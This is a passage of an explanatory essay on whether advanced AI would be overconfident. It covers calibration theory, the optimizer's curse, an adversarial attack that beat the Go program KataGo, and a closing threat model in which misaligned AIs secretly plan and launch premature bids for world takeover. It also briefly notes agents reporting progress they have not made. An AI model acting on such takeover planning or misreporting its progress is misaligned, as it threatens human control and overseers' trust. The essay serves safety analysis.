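| Unbiased | Half the time | Half the time | r/4 − 3c/8 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Underconfident | Half the time | Never | r/4 − c/8 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The overconfident individual does better than the underconfident one when r/2 − c/2 is greater than r/4 − c/8, or when r is more than 1.5 times c. The unbiased individual does worst in both examples.

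In a more realistic version, where the size of the error is normally distributed, overconfidence does better than underconfidence once r/c exceeds about 0.7, and worse below that. The threshold falls further if fights harm the winner less than the loser, to 0.45 if the winner bears only a fifth of c. Greater uncertainty about rivals also favors a larger bias, so Johnson and Fowler expect the worst overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, such as dealings with new enemies or new technologies.

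This does not undermine the efficiency argument, because the model's unbiased individuals do worse than an accurate agent could. They claim the resource whenever they think they are stronger, regardless of its value or the cost of a fight. An accurate agent that understood the game could get a higher average payoff than anyone in the table. Because the error is large and always the same size, such an agent could tell which way it had misjudged its rival and correct the mistake. It would then claim only when it was stronger, for an average payoff of r/2 − c/4, or 0.75 in the first example.

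When errors vary in size, no agent can correct them exactly. But an agent that can choose when to claim can always act as an overconfident rival would, without sharing its belief. Johnson and Fowler point out that overconfident individuals in their model act as if they had done a much harder calculation about risk, and that evolution may have favoured the bias because it took less time or effort than the calculation. Saving that time or effort is a good reason for an animal to be overconfident, but a poor one for a superintelligence.

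Training may make an AI overconfident from the start. Like natural selection, training usually rewards what a system does, not whether its beliefs are true, and Johnson and Fowler think that learning by trial and error could also spread overconfidence. If developers reinforce every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes, a model may learn to treat whatever it does as right. It would then be overconfident without having any reason to be, and would still have to discover the fault and remove it.

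Later work makes the human evidence look less decisive. In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals cannot see each other's confidence, so nobody gains by bluffing. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) adds bluffing to a similar contest. It describes bluffing as a risky but clear advantage, and overconfidence as potentially harmful to the individual who has it. *Overconfidence is universal?* questions whether people everywhere are overconfident. It points out that Johnson and Fowler's model can produce underconfidence just as well, and that they could only speculate that prizes were large enough during human evolution to favor overconfidence.

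A similar dispute concerns successful people, who don't seem to be especially well calibrated. On one view, calibration is one useful trait among many, and working on ambition or technical skill may bring more success than improving calibration. If so, an AI could also become very powerful while remaining overconfident, and correcting its overconfidence might even weaken useful traits such as persistence.

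The other view is that overconfidence seems to help because we look at the people who succeeded. Suppose a thousand people each stake their careers on a venture with a 1% chance of earning $50 million, while another thousand take jobs that earn them $1 million. About ten ventures will succeed, so the ten or so richest people will all be gamblers, even though the gamblers earned half as much on average. To find out whether overconfidence helps, we would have to look at everyone who tried. The research cited in *Overconfidence is universal?* is mixed. Overconfident chief executives make worse investments, and overconfident people are more likely to start businesses, most of which fail. But they also take on more ambitious projects and keep going when things get difficult.

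Selection for luck probably explains much of the overconfidence among successful people, because a career contains only a few big bets. It would explain much less about an AI that had succeeded at thousands of separate tasks. If such a system were still overconfident, the fault could not have hurt its performance on those tasks very much. But a system can keep working on a problem it expects to fail at if solving it would be valuable enough, so a superintelligence should be able to persist without overestimating its chances.

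### Danger before efficiency

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised a different objection in the comments on the Arbital article. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on epistemic efficiency. Being efficient relative to humans means roughly being smarter than they are in every way, whereas people worry about systems that are smarter in some ways. He argued that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes much when the last human advantage disappears. If anything, he thought, assuming an AI that is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

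If he is right, the first system that could do enormous harm may not be efficient. It might be far better than any human at breaking into computers and still overrate its understanding of politics, in ways an experienced diplomat could predict. It might also overrate its ability to build a safe successor, which would be dangerous even if it meant well. Large companies show that an agent can be powerful and still make mistakes that outsiders can see.

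A reply on Arbital defends the concept by arguing that enough raw cognitive power could plausibly produce efficiency. It adds that an AI that wasn't efficient in any domain would hardly matter, since it could not even play chess at a superhuman level. It also concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. The defense is compatible with Christiano's objection, because systems become efficient one domain at a time. They should get there first where results come quickly and with little effort, as in games and much of programming, and last for plans that nobody can rehearse.

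One might also argue that the first dangerous system won't matter for long, because other developers will soon have systems of similar ability with different weaknesses, and more capable ones will follow. Work on the first system's faults could then quickly become obsolete. This argument is reasonable as long as the first system does nothing irreversible and has little influence on what comes after it.

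Nobody knows how long the interval might last. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they don't know whether hallucinations will be easy or hard to fix. One clever trick might be enough, or it might take an invention as disruptive as the transformer. A fix would be very lucrative and many people are looking for one, so it could come soon. But several years of such efforts had not solved the problem when they wrote in mid-2025, so it could be unusually difficult.

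Even small error rates matter in ambitious projects, because these involve long chains of reasoning. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of being right throughout. Yudkowsky and Soares think unreliability could hold AI back for years, or could be the last obstacle before a sudden jump in ability. For their argument, they assume only that more reliable AIs will arrive eventually, by one route or another.

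The drop in wrong answers since then supports this argument. But a more reliable system will also take on harder tasks, and it may overrate itself on those as much as earlier systems did on easier ones.

The efficiency argument also doesn't establish when AI systems will stop being overconfident or how fast they will improve. It describes the end point of a process in which a system keeps finding and removing its errors until nobody can point to one it missed. This is a good reason to reject a story in which a true superintelligence makes a blunder that the storyteller can see coming. For systems that haven't reached that point, we have to measure how overconfident they are in each domain.

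## Why a system may be unable to check its own reliability

A system has to detect its overconfidence before it can correct it. This is easy when it has many past results to check, but a capable system will also take on tasks that nobody has done before. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong writer juggins, argues that even a superintelligence will fail at many of these.

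### Failure at the edge of ability

In the essay, juggins argues that agents who know relevant facts fail fewer times while learning a new skill, but thinks those facts mostly came from earlier attempts that people wrote down. No such record exists for something radically new, so the system has to learn by failing. More intelligence doesn't end this, in juggins's view, because there is always a harder task.

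The incompetence gap is the distance between what a system can attempt and what it can do reliably. A superintelligence might be able to start a new kind of physics experiment before it could run one safely. Juggins considers this an extra danger, since humans probably couldn't recognize such a system's errors.

A system that fails often is not necessarily overconfident, because it may expect to fail. Juggins suggests that a system aware of its limits might become risk-averse and refuse some of what we ask. Such a system would have a wide incompetence gap but be well calibrated.

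Limits on prediction don't imply overconfidence either. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so better measurements extend forecasts only slightly. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, but a forecaster who then switches to the averages can stay calibrated. Switching fails only when the averages themselves shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable too.

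Missing concepts are a better reason to expect overconfidence. An engineer who had never heard of metal fatigue could test an aircraft's strength thoroughly without thinking to check whether ten thousand flights would weaken it. Suppose the causes of failure she knows about ruin 2% of designs and fatigue ruins another 8%. She will estimate that 98% of her designs are safe when only 90% are, even if all her calculations are correct.

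A system could lower its confidence to reflect how often it has been surprised before, but this would help only if new fields surprised it about as often as old ones did, which is hard to know in advance.

Some readers of the essay doubted that a superintelligence would need much trial and error. One argued that existing data already contain enough hidden know-how to work out many things that no human has tried. Another expected that an extremely intelligent system would make almost no mistakes, because it would build simulations of atoms, then of molecules, cells, people and the world. A simulation made of millions of identical objects has few adjustable numbers, so the system could fit it with little data.

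This is plausible for much of chemistry and engineering. But if one of those few numbers is wrong, it is wrong for every object in the simulation, and every run will repeat the error.

### When more evidence makes overconfidence worse

Errors of this kind can make a system more overconfident as it gathers more evidence. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity by averaging n sources, such as instruments, experts or copies of a model. Each source's error is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.4. We can then split each error into a part that all the sources share, with variance 0.4, and a part of its own, with variance 0.6. Averaging shrinks only the separate parts:

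variance of the average = 0.4 + 0.6/n

An agent that assumes the sources are independent calculates a variance of 1/n instead. Its 95% interval therefore extends 1.96/√n to either side of the average. Dividing this by the true standard deviation gives

(1.96/√n) / √(0.4 + 0.6/n) = 1.96/√(0.6 + 0.4n)

With 10 sources, the interval extends 1.96/√4.6 = 0.91 true standard deviations each way, and a normally distributed error falls within that range only 64% of the time.

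| Sources | Interval the agent states | Interval it should state | How often the stated interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.96 | ±1.96 | 95% |
| 2 | ±1.39 | ±1.64 | 90% |
| 10 | ±0.62 | ±1.33 | 64% |
| 100 | ±0.20 | ±1.25 | 24% |

The agent's estimates get slightly more accurate, but its confidence grows much faster. A hundred of these sources provide only about as much information as two and a half independent ones. Agreement between AI models can be similarly uninformative, as it was among the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested.

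The agent could discover the correlation by noticing that its sources agree too closely. Their variance around their own average is about 0.6, while independent sources would have a variance of about 1. A set of 100 independent sources would agree this closely less than once in a thousand times. A set of 10 would do so about one time in five, so the agent would have little reason to suspect a correlation.

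This test works only if the agent already knows how accurate each source is. If it judges their accuracy by how closely they agree, it will mistake the shared error for precision. With 100 sources, its intervals would contain the truth only about 19% of the time.

An agent can test itself better by checking its intervals against some true answers. If the shared error varies from question to question, an agent with 100 sources would typically find that about four of the first five answers fall outside its intervals. If the intervals were sound, four or more would fall outside only about three times in 100,000. But the answers have to come from somewhere that doesn't share the error. A model that marks its own work, or has a close copy mark it, may score very well because the marker repeats the model's mistakes.

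### A reasoner that is certain of its own calibration

Perfect reasoning wouldn't remove the problem. A coherent Bayesian is an agent whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them on new evidence by Bayes's rule. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that if such an agent learns each outcome before making the next forecast, it must be certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run.

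The proof starts from the error in each forecast, which is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) minus the forecast. By the agent's own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever has happened before, so errors in the two directions should cancel out. After n forecasts, the agent expects the average error to have a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 forecasts. It gives a probability of 1 to the average error converging to zero as the number of forecasts grows. The same holds for any endless series of forecasts that the agent can pick out beforehand, such as those for every second task.

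The agent has this certainty whether or not it is justified. Suppose it starts out certain that each of its tasks has an independent 90% chance of success. If only 60% succeed, it will attribute the failures to bad luck and keep forecasting 90% forever, without breaking any law of probability.

An agent that starts out treating every success rate as equally likely does better. After 12 successes and 8 failures, it forecasts a 13/22, or 59%, chance of success on the next task. But if every second task is impossible and its hypotheses don't include that pattern, it will never learn to forecast failure for those tasks, even though it was certain that its forecasts for them would be calibrated.

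Dawid wrote that the theorem had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". Real forecasters often turn out to be miscalibrated, but a coherent forecaster cannot allow for the possibility that they will be.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot used a related result to accuse Bayesians of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Bayesian agents are also certain that they will converge on the truth about the hypotheses they consider. Belot showed that for many of these agents, the data streams that would keep them from converging are typical in a topological sense. Whatever such an agent has seen so far, the data could continue in a way that misleads it forever, yet it gives all these continuations together a probability of zero.

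The same holds for calibration. Suppose a hostile opponent hears each of an agent's forecasts, makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50%, and otherwise prevents it. The agent will have given every actual outcome a probability of at most 50%. It therefore gave twenty such outcomes in a row a probability of at most about one in a million, and an endless series of them a probability of zero.

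Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that Belot's topological standard is self-defeating, because an agent that met it would need extreme opinions about other things, such as whether observed frequencies ever settle down. Adam Elga argued in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that a Bayesian's certainty of reaching the truth comes from countable additivity, the axiom that lets us add up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities. Without that axiom, a Bayesian can admit some chance of never reaching the truth.

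Certainty about an infinite future has little practical importance, since the agent can still expect to make plenty of mistakes this year. But it can't expect its current forecasts to be too high on average, because if it did, it would already have lowered them. The agent is therefore epistemically efficient relative to itself, meaning that it can't predict which way its forecasts err, though somebody with other hypotheses may be able to.

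The best answer is probably that AI systems don't have to be perfectly coherent. A system can keep a separate record of its forecasts and overrule its own model when the record conflicts with it. To decide how much conflict to tolerate, it would need to know how its forecasts turned out.

### What logical induction guarantees

A real reasoner also lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an ideal reasoner with this limitation. The reasoner gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and revises those probabilities as it calculates further.

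"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A statement with a 90% probability costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it proves true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. If a recognizable class of statements cost 90 cents but only 60% of them were true, a trader could sell them at an average profit of 30 cents each. A logical inductor must eventually correct such prices.

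Garrabrant and colleagues prove that among statements an ideal reasoner considers about 90% likely, if the share that are true settles down, it settles near 90%. If the share never settles, it keeps coming back close to 90%. To guarantee that the average error goes to zero and stays there, they must also assume that the reasoner learns quickly enough whether earlier statements were true.

"Logical Induction" also proves a form of self-trust. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, a logical inductor already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. So it treats its later probabilities as better informed than its present ones.

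All these guarantees hold only in the limit. A reasoner could be badly overconfident about its first billion statements and still count as a logical inductor, because traders' winnings from those statements would be finite. Before the limit, it might also trust its later self too much. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far too slow to use, and we can't use the theorems to predict how many mistakes a practical system would make before an important decision.

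### KataGo's blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find a forecaster's errors. The forecaster was KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. To choose a move, it searches possible continuations while a neural network estimates its chance of winning from each position. It is still far stronger than most human players. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he won a three-game match against it in July 2026, according to the Korean newspaper Ilgan Sports.

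The opponent, called an adversary, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't see the network's weights. An early version beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game too soon. After the researchers blocked this trick, the adversary found a better one, using about 14% of the computing power it took to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

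For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that KataGo was still confident many moves after it could no longer win.

When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The extra search helped, but it relied on the same network, so it was like consulting more sources that share an error.

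The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers studied its games, then used its trick without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. Anyone who knew about the rings could therefore predict the direction of KataGo's error, even though KataGo was much better at Go.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, explains the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to fix it. Rings of this kind are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself for training, so it has too little data to learn how to handle them. Lessons from other fights between large groups don't carry over well enough. Its opponent in those training games also has the same blind spot and rarely punishes the mistake.

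An ordinary calibration test would also have missed the problem. If one test position in 10,000 contained such a ring, and KataGo gave itself a 99% chance of winning each time but always lost, its average overconfidence would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in about three years of public use, although many professionals practised with KataGo.

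### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, the KataGo team started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win, losing all 50 games even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

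Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some people had blamed the weakness on the design of KataGo's network at the time, which processed the board by building up from local patterns.

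| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained adversary | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice with rings, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four adversaries in the table used variants of the same trick. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained to handle one often failed against another.

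They also found an unrelated weakness. In one kind of position, KataGo gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Wu found that the network's estimates in these positions didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network never learned when it does.

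The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. A different network design may help too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined transformer layers with the older kind and reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But the network was tested on 24 recorded games, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is relatively easy to stop, so an adversary trained against the new network would be a harder test.

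KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and KataGo's training site lists one of them as its strongest network so far. There seem to be no published tests of these networks against the ring attack.

A superintelligence would have some advantages over KataGo, which learns nothing from a defeat until somebody retrains it. Even a human beginner would become suspicious after losing twice to the same strange strategy. A superintelligence could also train adversaries against copies of itself and correct the weaknesses they found. The nine rounds of training attempted this, but were limited mainly because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, so finding attacks with less computing power could make a big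 difference.

Doing the same for plans in politics or war would be much harder. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so an adversary can discover that KataGo's estimate was wrong by playing the game to the end. A system that tested a political plan against copies of itself would have to judge the outcome with its own model of how people behave, and that model could contain the error the system was looking for.

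## Why the plan an agent chooses tends to look better than it is

An agent can overrate its plans without having a blind spot like KataGo's. If it compares several plans and chooses the one with the highest estimated value, that estimate will probably be too high, even if the agent's estimates are right on average. The chosen plan usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the agent has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and wrote that decision analysts did not appreciate it.

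Economists see a version of this in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

### How large the overestimate is

Suppose an agent estimates the value of three plans, all worth exactly zero, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so the agent overrates its choice seven times in eight.

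To find the average overestimate for n plans, let Φ(v) be the chance that a single estimate is below v. The chance that all n are below v is Φ(v)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest estimate, and the mean of that density is

average overestimate = ∫ v × n Φ(v)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(v) dv

where φ is the normal density.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
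|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The figures for n up to 100 match the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last two come from the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

The overestimate grows slowly as the agent compares more plans, but going from ten plans to a thousand still more than doubles it. To keep it the same size, the agent would have to cut the standard deviation of its errors by more than half, which takes about 4.4 times as much independent evidence on each plan. With a hundred times as many plans, it would need about 440 times as much evidence in all.

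The effect holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. So the chosen plan's average overestimate can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent has some chance of choosing a plan that isn't the best.

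The overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good. If three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overrates its choice by only 0.07. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) Errors that all the plans share don't add to this effect, because they don't change which estimate is highest, but they still leave the agent wrong about every plan.

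### Shrinking the estimates

An agent can correct for the effect if it knows roughly how much plans really differ. Suppose the true values of plans of some kind have mean m and variance τ², and the agent's errors have variance σ². Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards the mean:

corrected estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

The fraction is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between plans.

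Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 plans whose true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and its estimates have errors that also have a standard deviation of 10. If the values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimates have a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1, and the highest will average 100 + 3.24 × 14.1 = 146. Because the values and errors have equal variances, the chosen plan's true value exceeds 100 by only half as much on average, which makes it 123. An agent that trusted its raw estimate would be 23 too high on average.

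Searching more widely is still worthwhile because it gets the agent a better plan, even though the agent overrates that plan by more. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) expresses the gain from choosing among robot actions as the gain from a perfect choice minus the loss from choosing wrongly. Here the best plan averages 132.4 and the chosen one 122.9, so the gain over a random plan is 32.4 − 9.5 = 22.9. With only ten plans to choose from, the gain and the overestimate would each have been 10.9.

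Shrinking each estimate separately removes a bias that comes from comparing them, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why. Each corrected estimate is already the average true value of the plan given everything the agent has seen. The agent's choice depends only on what it has seen, so choosing adds no new information and therefore no bias.

When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction changes how good the agent expects its plan to be, but not which plan it picks. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can also change the choice. *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a simulation of a charity evaluator that compares 15 well-studied programmes with 15 speculative ones. The two kinds are equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative ones are four times as large. Using the raw estimates,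 the evaluator picked a speculative programme 93% of the time and chose the wrong kind about 70% of the time. After the correction, it chose the right kind about 75% of the time.

### When the correction fails

Luke Muehlhauser called this solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), but the agent has to know both variances. One commenter expected the problem to be about as serious for a superintelligence, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

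If the agent in the example thought that true values had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, it would shrink its estimates by too little. The fraction would be 400/500, or 0.8, and the agent would expect its plan to be worth 137 when it is worth 123. It would make the same mistake if it thought its errors had a standard deviation of 5, because the fraction depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations.

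The agent can see that its estimates have a variance of about 200, but it can't tell from this how much of the variance is error. To find out, it needs records of how earlier plans turned out, or independent second estimates. Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that such records rarely exist for the novel causes some donors care about most. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior even for online experiments, which are easy to repeat. Relying on intuition doesn't help, because an agent that picks the plan that feels best is still picking the highest of several uncertain estimates.

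The correction fails worst when the agent doesn't realize that its errors are largest for the least familiar plans. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans are unlike anything the agent has tried, and its errors about those have a standard deviation of 40. One of these plans will almost always have the highest estimate, about 203 on average. If the agent moves every estimate halfway toward the average, it will expect this plan to be worth 152. The plan is really worth about 106, while the best-looking familiar plan would have been worth about 123.

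More searching can even make the choice worse. An agent that chooses from ten of these plans, nine familiar and one strange, gets a plan worth about 108. With a thousand to choose from, it almost always picks a strange one and gets 106. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar pattern in a model of competition, where the survivors' average skill can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

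Extreme errors can cancel the benefit of searching entirely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat each option's score as its true value plus an independent error. If large errors become rare quickly enough, as they do in a normal distribution, options with higher scores keep getting better on average, without limit. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones are less rare, and the true values are not heavy-tailed, the options with the highest scores are on average no better than random ones, because each score is almost entirely due to a huge error.

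Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models, which score text during training, and found mostly light-tailed scores. This is mildly reassuring about those models but is little evidence about estimates of large plans in the real world, where heavy tails are common. They also think the assumption of independent errors is probably false, even for reward models.

Where an error occurs matters as well as its size. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that errors tend to average out when the options come from a process that had no access to the score. When a search tries to maximize the score, even one rare region of wrongly scored options can make the score useless. The adversary that beat KataGo found such a region, and a planner that searches hard enough could find one in its own estimates.

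Modest error rates can also lead to many bad choices when good options are rare. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems, and a checker picked one. A perfect checker picked a right answer for 77% of the problems, compared with about 21% for random picking. When the experimenters reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts, its score fell to 53%, which erased over 40% of its advantage over random picking. If only one answer in 32 is right, a checker with that error rate passes about three wrong answers for every right one.

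### Small errors in long plans

Small overestimates of each step's chance of success can also compound into a large overestimate for the whole plan. If a plan has twenty independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, all twenty succeed 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time. An agent that believes each step's success rate is 99% when it is 95% is overconfident by 4 percentage points about each step and by 46 about the whole plan.

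| Steps | Chance the agent expects, at 99% per step | True chance, at 95% per step | Expected ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 8 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 62 |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether a guard is asleep, then twenty steps that each have a 95% chance of success could all succeed as often as 95% of the time. An agent that multiplied anyway would be badly underconfident. It would also underestimate its chances if it ignored other routes to the same goal.

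An agent can overrate a long plan even if its estimates for individual steps are unbiased, because it picks the plan that looks best. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, each with twenty independent steps. The true chance of success is 97.5% for every step, and so about 60% for every plan. If the agent's estimates for the steps are off by about one percentage point, as often too low as too high, the best-looking plan will appear to have about a 70% chance.

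### Testing, recovery and robust choices

An agent could do much to avoid these errors by getting feedback before it commits to a plan. The simplest remedy is to evaluate the chosen plan again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if the agent chooses a plan using one set of unbiased estimates and then estimates its value from a second, independent set, selection no longer inflates the estimate. Data scientists do this when they hold back some of their data to test the model they have picked.

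The second estimate has to come from new evidence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that repeated checks of the same candidate by the same checker are not independent. An agent can also undo the benefit of a second estimate by rejecting plans until one passes, because it is then selecting for lucky estimates again.

Testing individual steps takes many trials. A step that works 95% of the time will pass twenty trials in a row 36% of the time, so twenty successes don't show that it is 99% reliable. The chance that a 95% step passes every trial doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th trial. An agent can't provoke a government 59 times to find out how it will react, and even one rehearsal might reveal a secret plan.

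Recovery can help even more than testing. If the agent notices every failure and can retry each step once, with the same independent 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts do. Each step's reliability rises to 99.75%, and the twenty-step plan succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. If the agent misses one failure in five, the plan succeeds 79% of the time, and current agents sometimes report progress that hasn't happened. Retrying doesn't work for an irreversible step. In a secret plan, the first failure may also alert people who then make every later step harder, so the second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first.

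The agent could instead choose a plan that will still be good enough if its estimates are wrong. Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and picking the option that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it:

robustness = (estimate − minimum) / typical size of error

Suppose the agent needs a result of at least 100. A plan with an estimate of 150 and a typical error of 40 has a robustness of 1.25, while one with an estimate of 130 and a typical error of 10 has a robustness of 3, so the agent should choose the second. If it needed at least 140, it would have to choose the first. GiveWell does something similar to choosing the second plan when it restricts one of its funds to programmes with a large body of evidence from randomized trials.

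This method needs no feedback from the plan itself, so an agent can use it for a secret, irreversible action it will take only once. The agent doesn't need exact error sizes either, since doubling all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. But it must know which plans it is most likely to be wrong about, and it can learn that only from experience with other plans. If it treats a strange plan as no more uncertain than a familiar one, the plan it picks as robust will be the strange one with the inflated estimate.

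## The argument that a misaligned AI would act on a flawed plan first

An agent that picks the best-looking of many plans tends to overrate it, and a similar selection could happen among AIs. If several misaligned AIs are each deciding when to bid for power, the first to move will probably be one that overrates its readiness. A version of this argument from 2023 goes roughly as follows:

1. AI improves gradually, at no more than about five times the pace of the previous decade. For a while, AIs are therefore smarter than any single human but unable to defeat everyone together.
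2. Several leading AIs exist during this period, and they differ widely in how well they judge their own abilities.
3. Some of them are misaligned, and they aren't much more cautious than people.
4. Taking over the world is hard to rehearse, so an AI gets little feedback on whether its plan would work.
5. Each AI fears that a rival with different aims will move first, which presses it to hurry.
6. So an AI that wrongly believes it can win acts before one that really can.

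If some misaligned AIs overrate their chances of success and others underrate them, the ones that overrate them will tend to act first, even if the AIs aren't overconfident on average.

In this argument, the AI is like a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual resources. It might manipulate public opinion better than the US government does, because it can try out messages and see how people respond. It would be worse at fighting a war, because it can't practise one. It might rely instead on indirect evidence, such as confident claims in its training text that a superintelligence could easily build microscopic machines. It might also underestimate how much it needs people to keep power stations and chip factories running.

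The argument's proponent had a gut feeling, not backed by any calculation, that something like this has a more than 10% chance of happening, given assumptions that seemed moderately likely. If the assumptions had a 50% chance of being true, the overall chance would be more than 5%. The argument leaves open how many AIs there would be, how badly they would misjudge themselves and how much damage a failed attempt would do. It also doesn't define a serious attempt, so it is unclear whether one would include the failed attempt by ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody told to destroy humanity in 2023.

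### How early the first attempt would come

The blogger titotal (2024) quantified a similar argument in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready. In titotal's simulation, a thousand misaligned AIs prepare in secret. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses are independent and normally distributed around it, with a standard deviation of 2 years.

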